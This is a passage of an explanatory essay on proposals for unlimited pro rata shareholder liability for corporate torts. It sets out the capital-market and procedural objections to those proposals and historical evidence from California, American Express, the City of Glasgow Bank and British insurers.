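In the example, the people who hold shares in March must pay, even if they sell in April. Someone who sold in February or buys in April owes nothing. Managers could announce the date, and would have reason to, because few people would buy the shares until it was settled. Otherwise a court would choose the date and resolve doubts in favour of an earlier one.

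The rule is simpler than the one for national banks, which could make a person who sold shares within 60 days before a bank failed pay whatever the buyer could not. But it lets investors who profited from the drug for years escape liability by selling before managers know about the deaths. They will have to accept a lower price if the market already suspects a problem, but otherwise they lose nothing.

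Separating old and new shareholders also creates a conflict over settlements. Suppose the victims of the company with $10 billion of assets have a 25 percent chance of winning $30 billion at trial, and offer to settle for $7 billion. The new shareholders would prefer a trial, which would leave them with a company worth $7.5 billion on average, rather than $3 billion after a settlement. The old shareholders would prefer to settle, because they would then owe nothing, whereas a trial would cost them $5 billion on average. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore require managers to protect the old shareholders, for example by buying retroactive insurance against the claims, as happened after the MGM hotel fire. Where the expected claims are too large to insure, a separate committee might have to negotiate for the old shareholders.

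### Lenders and tort victims

The rule would leave limited liability in place for contract creditors. Lenders can bargain, and they also benefit when a company is divided into subsidiaries, because a bank that lends to one subsidiary can study that business and ignore the rest. Hansmann and Kraakman think their test for customers and employees is close to how courts already separate tort from contract, so they see little need for new law.

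They would also move contract creditors ahead of tort victims in bankruptcy, unless the company and its lenders agreed otherwise. Under present law, secured lenders are paid first, and unsecured lenders share what is left with the victims. Suppose the company with $10 billion of assets and $30 billion of damages also owes $4 billion to unsecured lenders. Victims now get about $8.8 billion of the assets. Under the proposal, the lenders would get their full $4 billion and victims would get the other $6 billion, so *A* in the formula would fall to $6 billion and shareholders would owe $24 billion.

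If the shareholders pay in full, the victims recover everything. If a receiver can collect only half, about the rate for failed national banks, the victims get $18 billion, twice as much as under present law. But if the receiver collects less than about 12 percent, the victims are worse off than under present law. The case for the new priority rule thus depends on being able to collect from shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman defend the rule by arguing that shareholders can usually judge and spread the risk of torts better than a company's many small suppliers can.

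### Insurance, directors' liability and veil-piercing

Lawmakers could instead require hazardous companies to carry insurance or hold more capital. Hansmann and Kraakman object that no single amount suits different industries and technologies, and that regulators rarely know enough to set one for each company. New York taxi companies, for instance, carried the legal minimum of insurance, which covered a small fraction of the cost of a serious accident. Simkovic uses tobacco to illustrate how little regulators may know. Many of the industry's scientists believed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but in 1999 the companies were still publicly denying that there was proof. Easterbrook and Fischel add that if every company had to hold enough money for its worst possible accident, the total would far exceed their likely combined losses.

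Under unlimited liability, each company decides how much risk to insure and how much to leave with its shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman still see compulsory insurance as a useful addition in some industries. In the 1970s, many American hazardous-waste companies were small and had little capital. A 1976 federal law required them to hold minimum assets or insurance and use more expensive equipment, and a 1980 law extended liability to other parties, including some parent companies and customers. The industry ended up with fewer, larger and better-funded companies. Because the two laws worked together, this example doesn't show how much either would have achieved alone.

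Making directors or officers pay the shortfall would threaten people who can prevent accidents, but hardly any director could pay $20 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman predict that careful people would spend too much on safety or, more likely, resign, and that people with little to lose would take the jobs for a high salary. This is a good argument against making managers pay the whole shortfall, but a weaker one against making them pay a smaller amount that they could manage. In New England, bank presidents with more to lose took fewer risks, and there was little sign that industry suffered.

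Veil-piercing is the alternative closest to the proposal, since it also makes shareholders pay. Many scholars would make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that a parent could escape a rule about wholly owned companies by selling 5 percent of a subsidiary, or escape a rule about majority owners by keeping 49 percent, and still control it. They also say that an earlier proposal, which covered companies with 25 or fewer shareholders, would have produced many risky companies with 26.

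Easterbrook and Fischel had similarly noticed that if courts held large taxi firms liable for all their cabs, owners with a single cab would have an advantage, even though large firms tend to carry more insurance. They concluded that courts should pierce the veil only when dividing a business has made it riskier than separate firms would be. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude instead that every shareholder should be liable, so that no one gains by reorganising. They expect the rule to be used mainly against parent companies and the owners of small firms, and only occasionally against public shareholders.

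### Leebron's opposite conclusion

David Leebron, a law professor at Columbia, studied the same problem at about the same time and wanted to keep limited liability for most companies. Hansmann and Kraakman discuss his working paper at length and credit him with the most systematic case that pro rata liability for torts would damage share markets much less than joint and several liability for all debts. Like them, he was sceptical of the usual defences of limited liability. He also noted that people regularly risk death or serious injury, which are worse than bankruptcy, for a little convenience.

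Leebron's main objection for public companies was that the cost of collecting from each shareholder would almost always be "so high that it would not be worth it". He thought investors would expect this and largely ignore the threat of liability. For closely held companies, he objected that owners often have much of their wealth in one business and cannot spread a large loss. He would have ended limited liability only for subsidiaries, where the shareholder is another company.

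Hansmann and Kraakman answer that institutions held 45 percent of American shares in 1990 and would be easy to find. A court could charge collection costs to any shareholder who contested an assessment and lost, and it would not need to collect from every small shareholder. They answer the point about risk by pointing to insurance, and suggest that courts could award lower damages against companies owned by a few individuals.

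The banking record counts against Leebron's strongest claim, since receivers collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders. But those assessments could not exceed par value, many of the banks were small and local, and the BancoKentucky litigation still took more than 16 years. Collecting an unlimited sum from shareholders across the world could be much harder. The disagreement is therefore largely an empirical one about how well courts could collect.

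### What remains unsettled

Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that defenders of limited liability now have the burden of justifying it. They say they have not proved unlimited liability superior, and that the remaining doubts depend on facts nobody has measured.

Hansmann and Kraakman consider evasion the most serious objection. Owners might give property to relatives, or sell dangerous businesses to "high rollers", people with enough money to satisfy lenders but not enough to pay for a disaster. In 1990 a Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 20 cents a barrel, and to move his family and assets to Switzerland, out of reach of American courts. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many such people have the skill to run a chemical plant. They also point out that companies already evade liability more cheaply by forming subsidiaries, so it is uncertain whether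 evasion would rise or fall overall.

Another difficulty is that shareholders may live where courts refuse to enforce the rule. The law professors Joseph Grundfest and Janet Cooper Alexander soon developed the objections based on capital markets and court procedure, respectively. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, observed that both critics objected to the enforcement of the rule rather than the policy behind it.

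Some also fear that courts would award excessive damages if they could reach shareholders' property. Hansmann and Kraakman call limited liability a crude check on courts, because it protects companies according to how little money they have, regardless of what they did wrong. They suggest that judges might be more careful if they knew that thousands of individuals would have to pay. Carney doubts that liability can deter harms no one could have foreseen. Courts could refuse damages for such harms, but they would have to judge correctly what a company could have known.

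Even if courts enforced the rule perfectly, personal bankruptcy would limit how much some shareholders paid. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep bankruptcy protection because a fresh start gives people a reason to go on working. The limit matters most for the founder of a risky company. In the example, a founder with 20 percent of the company has shares worth $2 billion before the disaster and would owe $4 billion after it. If nearly all of the founder's wealth was in those shares, it would already be gone, and bankruptcy would cancel most of the debt. A diversified pension fund with a small stake would pay its assessment in full, although it has far less influence over the company's safety.

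## Objections from capital markets and court procedure

Pro rata liability works only if someone can collect from a risky company's shareholders. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that the shares would move to people from whom nobody can collect. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, argued that courts could not collect even from ordinary American shareholders without help from Congress.

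### How shares could move out of reach

Grundfest argued that investors would make the rule irrelevant. According to Schley's summary, Grundfest expected that investors who had property to lose would buy shares only in safe companies. Shares in dangerous companies would go to investors who own little or whose property American courts cannot reach. The rule costs these investors nothing, so they can outbid anyone who expects to pay an assessment. The wealthier investors could then use derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a share price) to get back the returns they had given up.

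An invented example shows how such a trade might work. An American investor owns a million shares of the earlier company, which has a billion shares at $10 each and a 1 percent chance of a disaster that leaves shareholders owing $20 a share. The investor's shares are worth $10 million and carry a possible assessment of $20 million, an expected cost of $200,000.

The investor sells the shares to a fund in a country whose courts ignore American assessments. The two also sign a swap. The fund will pass on all dividends and any rise in the share price. The investor will pay the fund interest on $10 million, a fee of $50,000, and the amount of any fall in the price. The interest costs the investor little overall, because the $10 million from the sale can earn about as much. If the disaster happens, the results are:

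| | If the investor had kept the shares | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| American investor | Loses $10 million of stock and pays a $20 million assessment | Pays the fund $10 million, plus the $50,000 fee |
| Foreign fund | Not involved | Loses $10 million of stock, receives $10 million from the investor, keeps the fee and ignores the assessment |
| Victims | Collect $20 million on these shares | Collect nothing on these shares |

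The investor has paid $50,000 to avoid an expected cost of $200,000, and the whole saving comes at the victims' expense. If nearly all the shares moved this way, the share price would stop reflecting the possible assessment. The owners would again gain only $100 million from the $200 million precaution in the earlier example, so they would not want to buy it.

Companies could also help their investors avoid liability. Grundfest expected them to issue fewer shares and more convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, and warrants, which give holders the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Both can earn returns like those on shares, but their holders would not be shareholders when the assessment was made.

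### Hansmann and Kraakman's reply to Grundfest

Hansmann and Kraakman regard derivatives as a side issue. They argue that investors beyond the courts' reach could hold a fairly diversified set of dangerous companies without derivatives, since oil, chemicals, drugs and tobacco have little in common except their exposure to lawsuits. If enough of a company's shareholders can pay, derivatives even help by spreading the risk more widely. On this view, the rule's success depends on how many shares end up with people who will not pay.

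Convertible bonds alone do not increase that number. If the company in the example replaced 900 million of its billion shares with convertible bonds, each remaining share would owe $200 instead of $20. Victims would lose only if the remaining shareholders could not pay. In that case, Hansmann and Kraakman would have courts treat the bonds as shares.

Grundfest objected that companies could easily find a legitimate reason for issuing the bonds, such as cheaper capital. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that replacing even 90 percent of a large company's shares with bonds might save nothing, because hundreds or thousands of solvent shareholders could remain. Replacing almost all the shares would be conspicuous. It would also destroy the market for them, which would make bonds that convert into shares unappealing, and it would give the bondholders control of the company.

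They add that American companies can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, yet they still have shareholders and pay dividends. The comparison suggests that companies would not abandon ordinary shares to avoid liability. It does not answer Grundfest's main point, that companies could keep ordinary shares and attract different shareholders.

An investment bank might also set up a fund that owns only the stock of one dangerous company and raises money by selling debt and options. Hansmann and Kraakman think a court would see that the fund existed only to evade liability, and would divide the assessment among its investors in proportion to their investments. The BancoKentucky decision supports this view.

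The same approach could defeat the swap in the example. Hansmann and Kraakman see no need to regulate derivatives, except those issued by the company or one of its shareholders. The foreign fund is a shareholder, so a court could treat the American investor as the real owner. This would be harder if a foreign bank stood between them, because the investor's contract would then be with the bank, which owned no shares.

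### Foreign shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman admit that foreign ownership is the most difficult problem, since no American law can make a foreign court enforce an assessment. They suggest that in dangerous industries, such as drugs and chemicals, at least 60 percent of shareholders should have to be ones American courts can reach. These would include American residents, institutions with substantial assets in the United States, and solvent investors from countries that had agreed by treaty to let American courts hear these claims. A company could avoid the requirement by buying a very large amount of liability insurance. They chose 60 percent arbitrarily and say that 50 or 80 might be better.

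Grundfest replied that the requirement might violate treaties that promise foreign companies equal treatment, and that foreigners could evade it by setting up an American investment company to hold the shares. Hansmann and Kraakman reject the treaty argument because the requirement would only remove an advantage that foreign companies have over American-owned ones. They accept the point about investment companies and would treat the people who own such a company as the shareholders.

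Such a limit does more for safety than for compensation. Suppose unreachable investors hold 40 percent of the company in the example and would buy more if they could. The other 60 percent of the shares must go to people who expect to pay the assessment, and they will buy only if the price is $0.20 lower. Because all the shares trade at the same price, that price reflects the full expected assessment, and managers who care about the share price have the full incentive to prevent the disaster. But if the disaster happened, the unreachable investors would still leave $8 billion of the $20 billion shortfall unpaid.

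Hansmann and Kraakman mention a refinement that would make the reachable shareholders cover the whole shortfall. In the example, those shareholders would owe about $33 a share instead of $20, and the company could pay them higher dividends in return.

If liability is unlimited, Grundfest's prediction depends on whether investors beyond the reach of the courts can afford nearly all the shares of dangerous companies. If they can't, investors who expect to pay damages must buy the rest, and the share price will still fall. Derivatives matter more here than Hansmann and Kraakman allow, because a fund beyond the courts' reach that has passed its market risk to an American investor can hold far more stock than it could safely hold by itself.

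Foreign owners are probably easier to find now than in 1992, when Grundfest thought it could be "virtually impossible" to identify people who held shares through Liechtenstein companies or secret bank accounts. Simkovic replies that governments have since gathered much of this information to stop tax evasion, money laundering and the funding of terrorism, and that the United States and the European Union have successfully pressed tax havens to disclose it. Foreign courts may still refuse to collect from owners who have been identified, so LoPucki would bar people who leave such judgments unpaid from doing business in the United States.

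Simkovic would also make convertible bonds and warrants less useful for evasion by extending pro rata liability to everyone who finances the company, including its lenders. Someone who held 10 percent of the company's total securities by value for 20 percent of the time it was causing harm would owe 2 percent of the shortfall. Simkovic concedes that companies could respond by leasing equipment from their backers instead of borrowing from them. The change would also give up an advantage of the original proposal, that lenders could ignore the risk of torts.

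Hansmann and Kraakman have good answers to schemes that an American court can undo. To deal with ordinary foreign ownership, they need a regulator to decide which industries are dangerous, track who owns the shares and set the amount of insurance required. They doubt that regulators can set such amounts well, but reply that this one could be crude and deliberately too high, since its purpose is to make companies prefer shareholders whom courts can reach. That is reasonable, but relying on a regulator makes the rule less simple than it first appeared.

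### Which state's law applies

Alexander's argument concerns shareholders who live in the United States and have not tried to evade liability. In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) test it with a hypothetical case. Poisonous gas leaks from a chemical plant in Illinois and does $10 billion of damage. The plant belongs to a subsidiary with $20 million of net assets, whose parent company has $5 billion. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, which protects shareholders from tort liability, but Illinois has adopted unlimited pro rata liability. An investor in Massachusetts with a $100 million portfolio owns $50,000 of the parent's stock.

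If Illinois can apply its own law to everyone, the victims get the parent's $5 billion and can claim almost $5 billion more from its shareholders, including nearly $50,000 from the Massachusetts investor. As Hansmann and Kraakman read Alexander, the victims would get only the subsidiary's $20 million.

One reason is the internal affairs doctrine, which applies the law of a company's state of incorporation to matters such as shareholder voting. Alexander argued that the doctrine also covers shareholders' liability for torts, and that the Constitution may require this. She relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law, and on *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America*, a 1987 U.S. Supreme Court decision. If she is right, Illinois could impose the new rule only on companies incorporated in Illinois, and they could escape it by reincorporating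 in Delaware.

Hansmann and Kraakman answer that the *CTS* case was about voting and that the *Restatement* is ambiguous. Its section on shareholder liability refers to "creditors for corporate debts" and does not mention torts, while comments on other sections give torts as an example of acts that the laws of different states can govern. Hansmann and Kraakman would apply Delaware law only to lenders and other contract creditors, who can find out where a company is incorporated and adjust their terms. Otherwise, Delaware could attract companies by letting them injure people in Illinois without paying for the harm. They assume no one would expect Illinois to honor a Delaware law that limited a company's own tort liability to the par value of its stock, which is usually zero.

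Older cases also support them. California's old rule of unlimited pro rata liability also covered companies from other states that did business there. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this against out-of-state shareholders in *Pinney v. Nelson* (1901) and *Thomas v. Matthiessen* (1914). *Thomas* involved an Arizona company whose charter exempted shareholders from liability for its debts.

Alexander argued that these cases were different because the shareholders had accepted California law. In *Thomas*, the shareholder had made an agreement before the company existed that excluded personal liability but also provided for the company to do business in California. The Court held that he could not accept the business there without also accepting the liability. The case is good authority against an investor who helps plan a business in a state, but weaker against someone who buys a few shares in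 a national company through a broker. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that the law was not settled.

### Which court can hear the claim

Even if Illinois law applied, an Illinois court would need personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over a particular defendant, to try the investor in Massachusetts. The Constitution requires the defendant to have enough connection with the state to make a trial there fair. Alexander argued that small shareholders lack that connection because they cannot control what the company does in Illinois. This argument does not cover a partner in a business or a parent company that runs its subsidiary, since they do have control.

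She cited *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that owning stock in a Delaware company did not by itself give Delaware courts power over the owners. She also cited *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), in which the Court held that an Oklahoma court had no power over a New York car dealer whose customers had an accident while driving in Oklahoma.

Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the stock in *Shaffer* had nothing to do with the lawsuit, whereas under their rule the stock is the reason the shareholder owes money. They say people buy shares to profit from the company's business wherever it operates. They also point out that shareholders would not have to travel to Illinois. The company would defend the case for them, and each shareholder could later dispute only whether he or she owned the shares on the relevant date.

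Hansmann and Kraakman add that an Illinois court can already wipe out a distant shareholder's investment. Suppose a widower in Massachusetts has put all his savings into an oil company worth $30 billion. If an Illinois court orders the company to pay $40 billion for a spill, he loses everything. They find it odd that the same court could not take $50,000 from an investor with $100 million.

Hansmann and Kraakman's best point is that the company would act for its shareholders, which would remove much of the burden that the constitutional test is meant to prevent. But the company may not represent all of them well. For example, former shareholders who remain liable may want a settlement that current shareholders oppose. Hansmann and Kraakman would let shareholders object on this ground in some cases.

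Their claim that the shareholders "own the plant" is less convincing. Schley notes that a company owns its property, so an Apple shareholder cannot walk into a shop and take an iPad. The widower's case has a similar weakness, because the Illinois court takes the oil company's money and never orders the widower to do anything.

### What a federal statute could do

Hansmann and Kraakman agree with Alexander that a federal law would be better than separate state laws. Alexander described federal legislation that she considered constitutional and compatible with other reforms for lawsuits with many victims. A federal rule would override Delaware's, and Congress could let one federal court hear claims against shareholders anywhere in the country. Most of her objection therefore concerns adoption by individual states. Hansmann and Kraakman still think a state could try the rule first, provided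 it gave investors clear notice and applied it only to later torts.

They would have Congress send all the claims from a disaster to one court and make shareholders directly liable for whatever the company could not pay. Shareholders could not reargue whether the company was at fault. Double liability suggests that these procedures matter, because federal law made bank shareholders liable, but BancoKentucky's receiver still had to sue them wherever they lived.

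Hansmann and Kraakman admit that Congress would be reluctant to pass such reforms, but say the same is true of unlimited liability. A federal statute would also leave the problem of foreign shareholders unsolved.

### The cost of collecting small sums

In a large company, pro rata liability might require hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, as LoPucki points out. A claim is worth pursuing only if the amount owed, multiplied by the chance of collecting it, exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose the chance is one in two, about the rate for failed national banks. If an uncontested claim costs $1,000 and a contested one costs $10,000, the smallest holdings worth pursuing are:

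| | Shareholders owe $20 a share | Shareholders owe $2 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested claim | 100 shares | 1,000 shares |
| Contested claim | 1,000 shares | 10,000 shares |

At $10 a share, these holdings were worth between $1,000 and $100,000 before the disaster. Small investors are therefore safest when the shortfall is small, and a very large disaster makes more of them worth suing.

When small investors are not worth suing, the loss to victims depends on how much of the company those investors own. Suppose two million people have 50 shares each, which together make up a tenth of the stock. If shareholders owe $20 a share, each of these investors owes $1,000 and together they owe $2 billion. Suing all of them would cost $2 billion and bring in $1 billion, so no one would do it. The victims would lose a tenth of what shareholders owe them, but could still pursue the other nine-tenths.

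Hansmann and Kraakman propose charging collection costs to shareholders who refuse to pay. In the example, this would reduce the smallest holding worth pursuing from 100 shares to 50 when claims are uncontested. Some holdings would still be too small to pursue, because people who cannot pay the assessment cannot pay the costs either. The larger benefit would be that people who have the money but hope to be ignored would have more reason to pay promptly, since refusing could raise a $1,000 bill to $2,000.

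Brokers could reduce the cost much further, because they already know who owns the shares in their customers' accounts. A law could require them to bill customers for an assessment and to withhold the money from the other investments of those who did not pay. If this cost $10 an account, with the same one-in-two chance of collecting, it would be worth pursuing even the owner of a single share for a $20 assessment. But a broker can withhold only what is in the account. A customer whose account held only the failed company's shares would still have to be sued, and others could empty their accounts if they saw the assessment coming.

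Collecting from a mutual fund would cost little if the fund itself owed the assessment, since one claim would cover thousands of investors. But a fund might arrange to hold shares only as an agent for its customers, which would turn one large claim into many small ones. The statute would have to specify whether the fund or its customers were liable.

These difficulties would seldom arise if, as Hansmann and Kraakman expect, most cases involved parent companies or a few owners.

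### How many victims go unpaid

The procedures needed to collect from shareholders would be hard to justify if companies almost always paid their victims, as Schley believes. Schley argues that insurers, lenders, directors and officers all have reasons to keep a company able to pay its debts, which also protects victims. Schley also cites a study which found that share prices in California did not rise when the state introduced limited liability. They should have risen if the change gave shareholders a way to avoid paying for harm. Grundfest likewise considered the evidence that limited liability makes companies much more willing to take risks "hardly overwhelming".

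The asbestos bankruptcies are an important counterexample, and Simkovic gives a reason others may be hard to see. A company can sell its assets, distribute the money to its investors and dissolve without becoming insolvent. In most states the buyer does not take on the old company's liabilities, so people who discover their injuries later may have no one to sue. A count of bankruptcies would miss these cases.

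LoPucki argues that the problem is enormous, citing Simkovic's conservative estimate that businesses shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto other people in 2017, more than a fifth of American national income. Simkovic took the accountant Ralph Estes's 1994 estimate of the social costs of business and adjusted it for inflation. The result does not measure the cost of limited liability, because Estes included businesses that were not corporations and harms that did not depend on whether a company could pay. Almost half of his total came from price-fixing, monopolies and deceptive advertising, and much of the rest came from pollution and workplace cancer.

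Simkovic also cites a lower estimate from 1999, equal to about $900 billion in 2017. Its figure for workplace cancer, $274.7 billion, is the same as Estes's, so it does not appear to be independent. Neither estimate measures how much companies failed to pay because they ran out of money.

Schley concedes that a company with a reasonable amount of capital will sometimes leave victims unpaid, but says that lenders sometimes go unpaid too, as do people injured by individuals without money. Lenders, however, charge interest for the risk. And capital that is reasonable for a company's ordinary liabilities may be far too little for a rare disaster.

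How rarely victims go unpaid is also a poor guide to the size of the problem. Suppose 100 independent companies like the one in the example each had a 1 percent chance of leaving $20 billion of damage unpaid. There would be a 37 percent chance that none of them had a disaster, and an observer might then conclude that victims always get their money. Yet the expected unpaid damage would be $20 billion, or $200 million per company.

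## Evidence from share markets and from polluting subsidiaries

Grundfest and Alexander predicted how investors and courts would respond to unlimited liability for torts. Some companies have traded publicly while their shareholders had unlimited liability for all kinds of debt, and the history of these companies shows whether wealthy people will hold such shares. It is weaker evidence about whether unlimited liability makes companies more careful, because few of them ever faced claims larger than their assets. The best evidence on that point comes from parent companies, after a 1998 court ruling reduced their liability for pollution by their subsidiaries.

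### California's general rule

Under California's constitutions of 1849 and 1879, each shareholder owed a pro rata share of every debt of the company, with no cap. A supplier owed $10,000 could claim $100 from someone with 1 percent of the stock. The supplier could sue shareholders without first suing the company, but each shareholder could contest the debt afresh. Creditors could waive their claims against shareholders by contract, and those claims expired three years after the company took on the debt.

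The rule ended in stages. Voters approved a constitutional amendment in November 1928, and from August 1929 a California company could obtain limited liability by adding "Limited" or "Ltd." to its name. In August 1931 a new corporate code gave limited liability to California companies generally, though not to banks.

Weinstein (2000), in *Limited Liability in California*, used these events to test what limited liability was worth to investors. If it was valuable, shares in California companies should have outperformed shares in similar companies elsewhere in the months when the change became more likely. Weinstein compared the half-dozen California companies on the New York Stock Exchange, all oil companies or utilities, with eight oil companies and utilities incorporated in other states. Across all the months when legislators or voters acted, the California shares outperformed the others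 by 0.2 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Weinstein's published article on these prices, *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (2003), also found no detectable effect.

The test covered so few companies that, in any one month, the gap between the two groups had to reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. A gain of 5 or 10 percent would have mattered a great deal to shareholders but could easily have gone undetected. Prices for several dozen smaller California companies show no general gain either, but many of those shares cost less than a dollar and seldom traded.

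Companies were also slow to use the new protection. Of the California companies on the New York exchange, only Southern California Edison changed its name to get it. Pacific Lighting was another of these companies, and its board minutes contain no mention of the subject, although the board used a different amendment from the same ballot. Across the state, the number of corporate name changes fell by more than 15 percent in the first year, while the number of new companies rose slightly.

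Shareholders may have been indifferent because nobody was collecting from them. Weinstein found no case in which creditors had tried to collect from the shareholders of a publicly traded California company. At a hearing in 1928, a lawyer for the state's investment bankers said that suing large numbers of small shareholders was too expensive to be worthwhile. According to the minutes, creditors relied on the rule mostly when one person owned at least half of the stock. The only organised group that still opposed repeal represented San Francisco businesses that sold goods on credit and could not easily get a personal guarantee for every order. Weinstein (2005), in *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers*, concluded that it was lawyers who had wanted the change.

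The flat share prices in California give little support to Schley's argument that limited liability does not help shareholders avoid paying for harm. Lenders could accept lower interest from California companies because shareholders were liable for the debts, so repeal should have cost shareholders roughly as much in interest as it saved them in risk. Repeal could still have helped shareholders escape tort claims, but lawsuits large enough to bankrupt a company were almost unknown in 1928, and Weinstein found no mention of torts in the debate over the new code.

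Other evidence suggests that investors did take the rule seriously. Bargeron and Lehn (2012), in *La relevancia de la responsabilidad limitada*, a set of extracts on a Spanish law blog, report that shares in California companies traded less than a fifth as often as shares in comparable companies from other states. In the crash of October 1929, California shares lost 12 percent, adjusted for the market, while shares in the other companies lost 3 percent. The larger loss is consistent with investors fearing for their other property.

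These results are compatible with Weinstein's. If limited liability made shares easier to sell, it should have raised their price somewhat, but Weinstein's tests could have missed a modest rise. Shares under California's rule could therefore trade, though probably less freely than shares with limited liability.

Bargeron and Lehn also found that California companies' assets were less risky while the rule lasted. This is some evidence that unlimited liability changed conduct, as it seems to have done among California's bank managers in the 1890s. But founders could choose where to incorporate, and cautious founders may have minded California's rule less.

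California could apply its liability rule to companies from other states, but in 1905 and 1906 English courts refused to enforce it against an English shareholder of an English company that did business in California. The case is an example of the problem with foreign shareholders that Hansmann and Kraakman concede.

### American Express and the salad-oil scandal

American Express began around 1850 as a parcel carrier and later made most of its money from traveller's cheques. It was a joint-stock company under New York law, not a corporation, and its shareholders had unlimited pro rata liability until 1965. Investors knew about this liability. When the Chase bank bought nearly all the stock in 1929, Time magazine noted that people had long speculated about what the shareholders would owe if the company failed.

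American Express stock was widely held again by the 1950s. Peter Grossman (1995), in *The Market for Shares of Companies with Unlimited Liability*, found that it traded regularly among a diverse group of shareholders and that investors did not consider it especially risky. (He is not the Grossman who studied double liability at banks.) He estimated that the share price moved only about half as much as the market. In October 1963, 25 investment companies, including mutual funds, owned 6.3 percent of the shares. This is good evidence that a market in shares with unlimited liability can exist, but American Express was profitable and had no obvious prospect of ruin.

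That changed in November 1963. A warehousing subsidiary had certified to lenders that a commodities dealer, Anthony DeAngelis, was storing some 850 million pounds of vegetable oil in tanks in New Jersey, but most of it was water. Weinstein (2005), in *Don't Leave Home Without It*, points out that the subsidiary had issued receipts for more oil than the Census Bureau reported in stock nationwide.

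American Express shares fell from $60 to $30 within days. By the end of the year, newspapers reported that claims might reach $150 million, and later estimates were higher. All the company's shares were then worth about $162 million. The company denied legal liability because the subsidiary was a separate corporation, but said it felt a moral obligation to pay something. It eventually settled for $60 million, or $32 million after tax, and its shareholders never received an assessment.

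With about 4.4 million shares outstanding, the settlement cost roughly $7 a share after tax, less than a quarter of the initial fall in the price. Fear of a personal assessment may explain part of the difference, but investors also had ordinary reasons to sell, since they did not know how large the claims would be or whether customers would still trust the company's cheques. Even so, the shares kept trading, with some funds selling at the end of 1963 and others buying more. The shares did not all pass to people with nothing to lose, the outcome Grundfest later predicted for dangerous companies, although this danger came as a surprise and investors had little time to rearrange their holdings.

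The scandal gives less reason to hope that unlimited liability improves conduct. American Express's shareholders had unlimited liability, yet the company did not check a client who supplied all of its warehousing subsidiary's profit. New York law may be part of the reason. It let the board choose its own members and did not require the company to hold shareholder meetings or publish its results, so shareholders carried the risk without much power or information. The company had also put the warehousing business in a subsidiary with $100,000 of capital, so creditors would have had to pierce the subsidiary's limited liability before they could rely on the unlimited liability of American Express's own shareholders.

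American Express became an ordinary corporation in June 1965, though its shareholders remained liable for earlier obligations. *Don't Buy Shares without It* (Weinstein 2008) found that the change had little effect on the company's value. The shares became less risky, moving less strongly with the market and varying less for reasons specific to the company. Risk should fall when shareholders can no longer lose more than they invested, so this finding counts against Leebron's view that investors would largely ignore the threat of such losses. But the evidence comes from a single company, which was also recovering from a scandal.

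### The City of Glasgow Bank

Shareholders of the City of Glasgow Bank did have to pay when it failed. British banks in the nineteenth century ranged from limited to fully unlimited liability (Turner 2009, *'The last acre and sixpence'*), and the City of Glasgow was one of the unlimited ones. Its collapse in 1878 was the largest failure of a British commercial bank before the recent financial crisis (Button, Knott and colleagues, *Desperate adventurers and men of straw*). Depositors lost nothing, but most of the bank's 1,800 shareholders went bankrupt, according to a research summary from the London School of Economics.

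Joint and several liability spread the losses from shareholders who could not pay to those who could. Suppose 100 shareholders each own £1,000 of stock in a bank that fails with a shortfall of £500,000. Each owes £5,000 at first. If 60 of them have nothing, the other 40 owe £12,500 each, which may ruin some of them too.

People who had never invested their own money in the bank also had to pay. In a test case in 1879, the House of Lords held that trustees who owned the bank's shares on behalf of others were personally liable, beyond the value of the trust. The Spectator's *The Law Lords on the Liability of Trustees* called the judgment another "nail in the coffin of Unlimited Liability". The U.S. Congress had exempted trustees of national bank shares from such liability in 1864.

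Acheson and Turner (2008), in *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*, found no support in ownership records, trading data or stock prices for two beliefs that many historians have held. The first is that investors fled from other unlimited banks after this failure, and the second is that the failure exposed how many of the shareholders were people of very modest means. Acheson, Hickson and Turner (2010), in *Does limited liability matter?*, compared British banks under different liability rules and concluded that the rule made no apparent difference to how easily their shares traded.

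This conflicts with the fivefold gap in trading that Bargeron and Lehn found. The British comparison has the advantage of covering a single industry, whereas California companies may have differed from the others in ways that also affected trading. It is also the strongest available evidence on whether a market can survive a disaster, because these investors had just watched shareholders of a similar bank lose everything.

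As evidence about how liability affects conduct, the case shows only that unlimited liability does not prevent every failure. We cannot tell from one collapse how many others the rule prevented, and Turner later linked limited liability to more British bank failures. Creditors were repaid in full, which rarely happened under American double liability, but the cost to shareholders was politically hard to sustain.

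### Reserved liability and British insurers

Parliament responded with the Companies Act of 1879, which let unlimited banks adopt reserved liability. Shareholders pay only part of a share's face value when it is issued, and the company can demand a reserved portion of the rest only if it is being wound up. A holder of a £100 share with £20 paid and £80 reserved could owe at most £80 more. *The case for tiered liability* (2025) describes the act as a step towards limited liability for all shareholders. Some people at the time wanted stricter liability for insiders than for outside investors, but their proposals failed.

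British insurance companies also sold shares on which investors had paid only part of the face value. The figures below come from an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024):

| Year | Insurance companies | Companies whose shareholders could owe more | Average further liability per £1 paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 125 | 96.7% | £5.67 |
| 1900 | 163 | 93.5% | £4.73 |
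| 1930 | 96 | 74.4% | £1.39 |
| 1965 | 63 | 15.0% | £0.01 |

In 1880 the average insurer's shareholders could owe more than five times what they had paid in, far more than the shareholders of an American national bank. *Why did shareholder liability disappear?*, by Bogle, Campbell and colleagues, found that investors bought the shares anyway but wanted a higher return for bearing the liability. The paper attributes the liability's disappearance to mergers, which created larger insurers that could pool their risks better.

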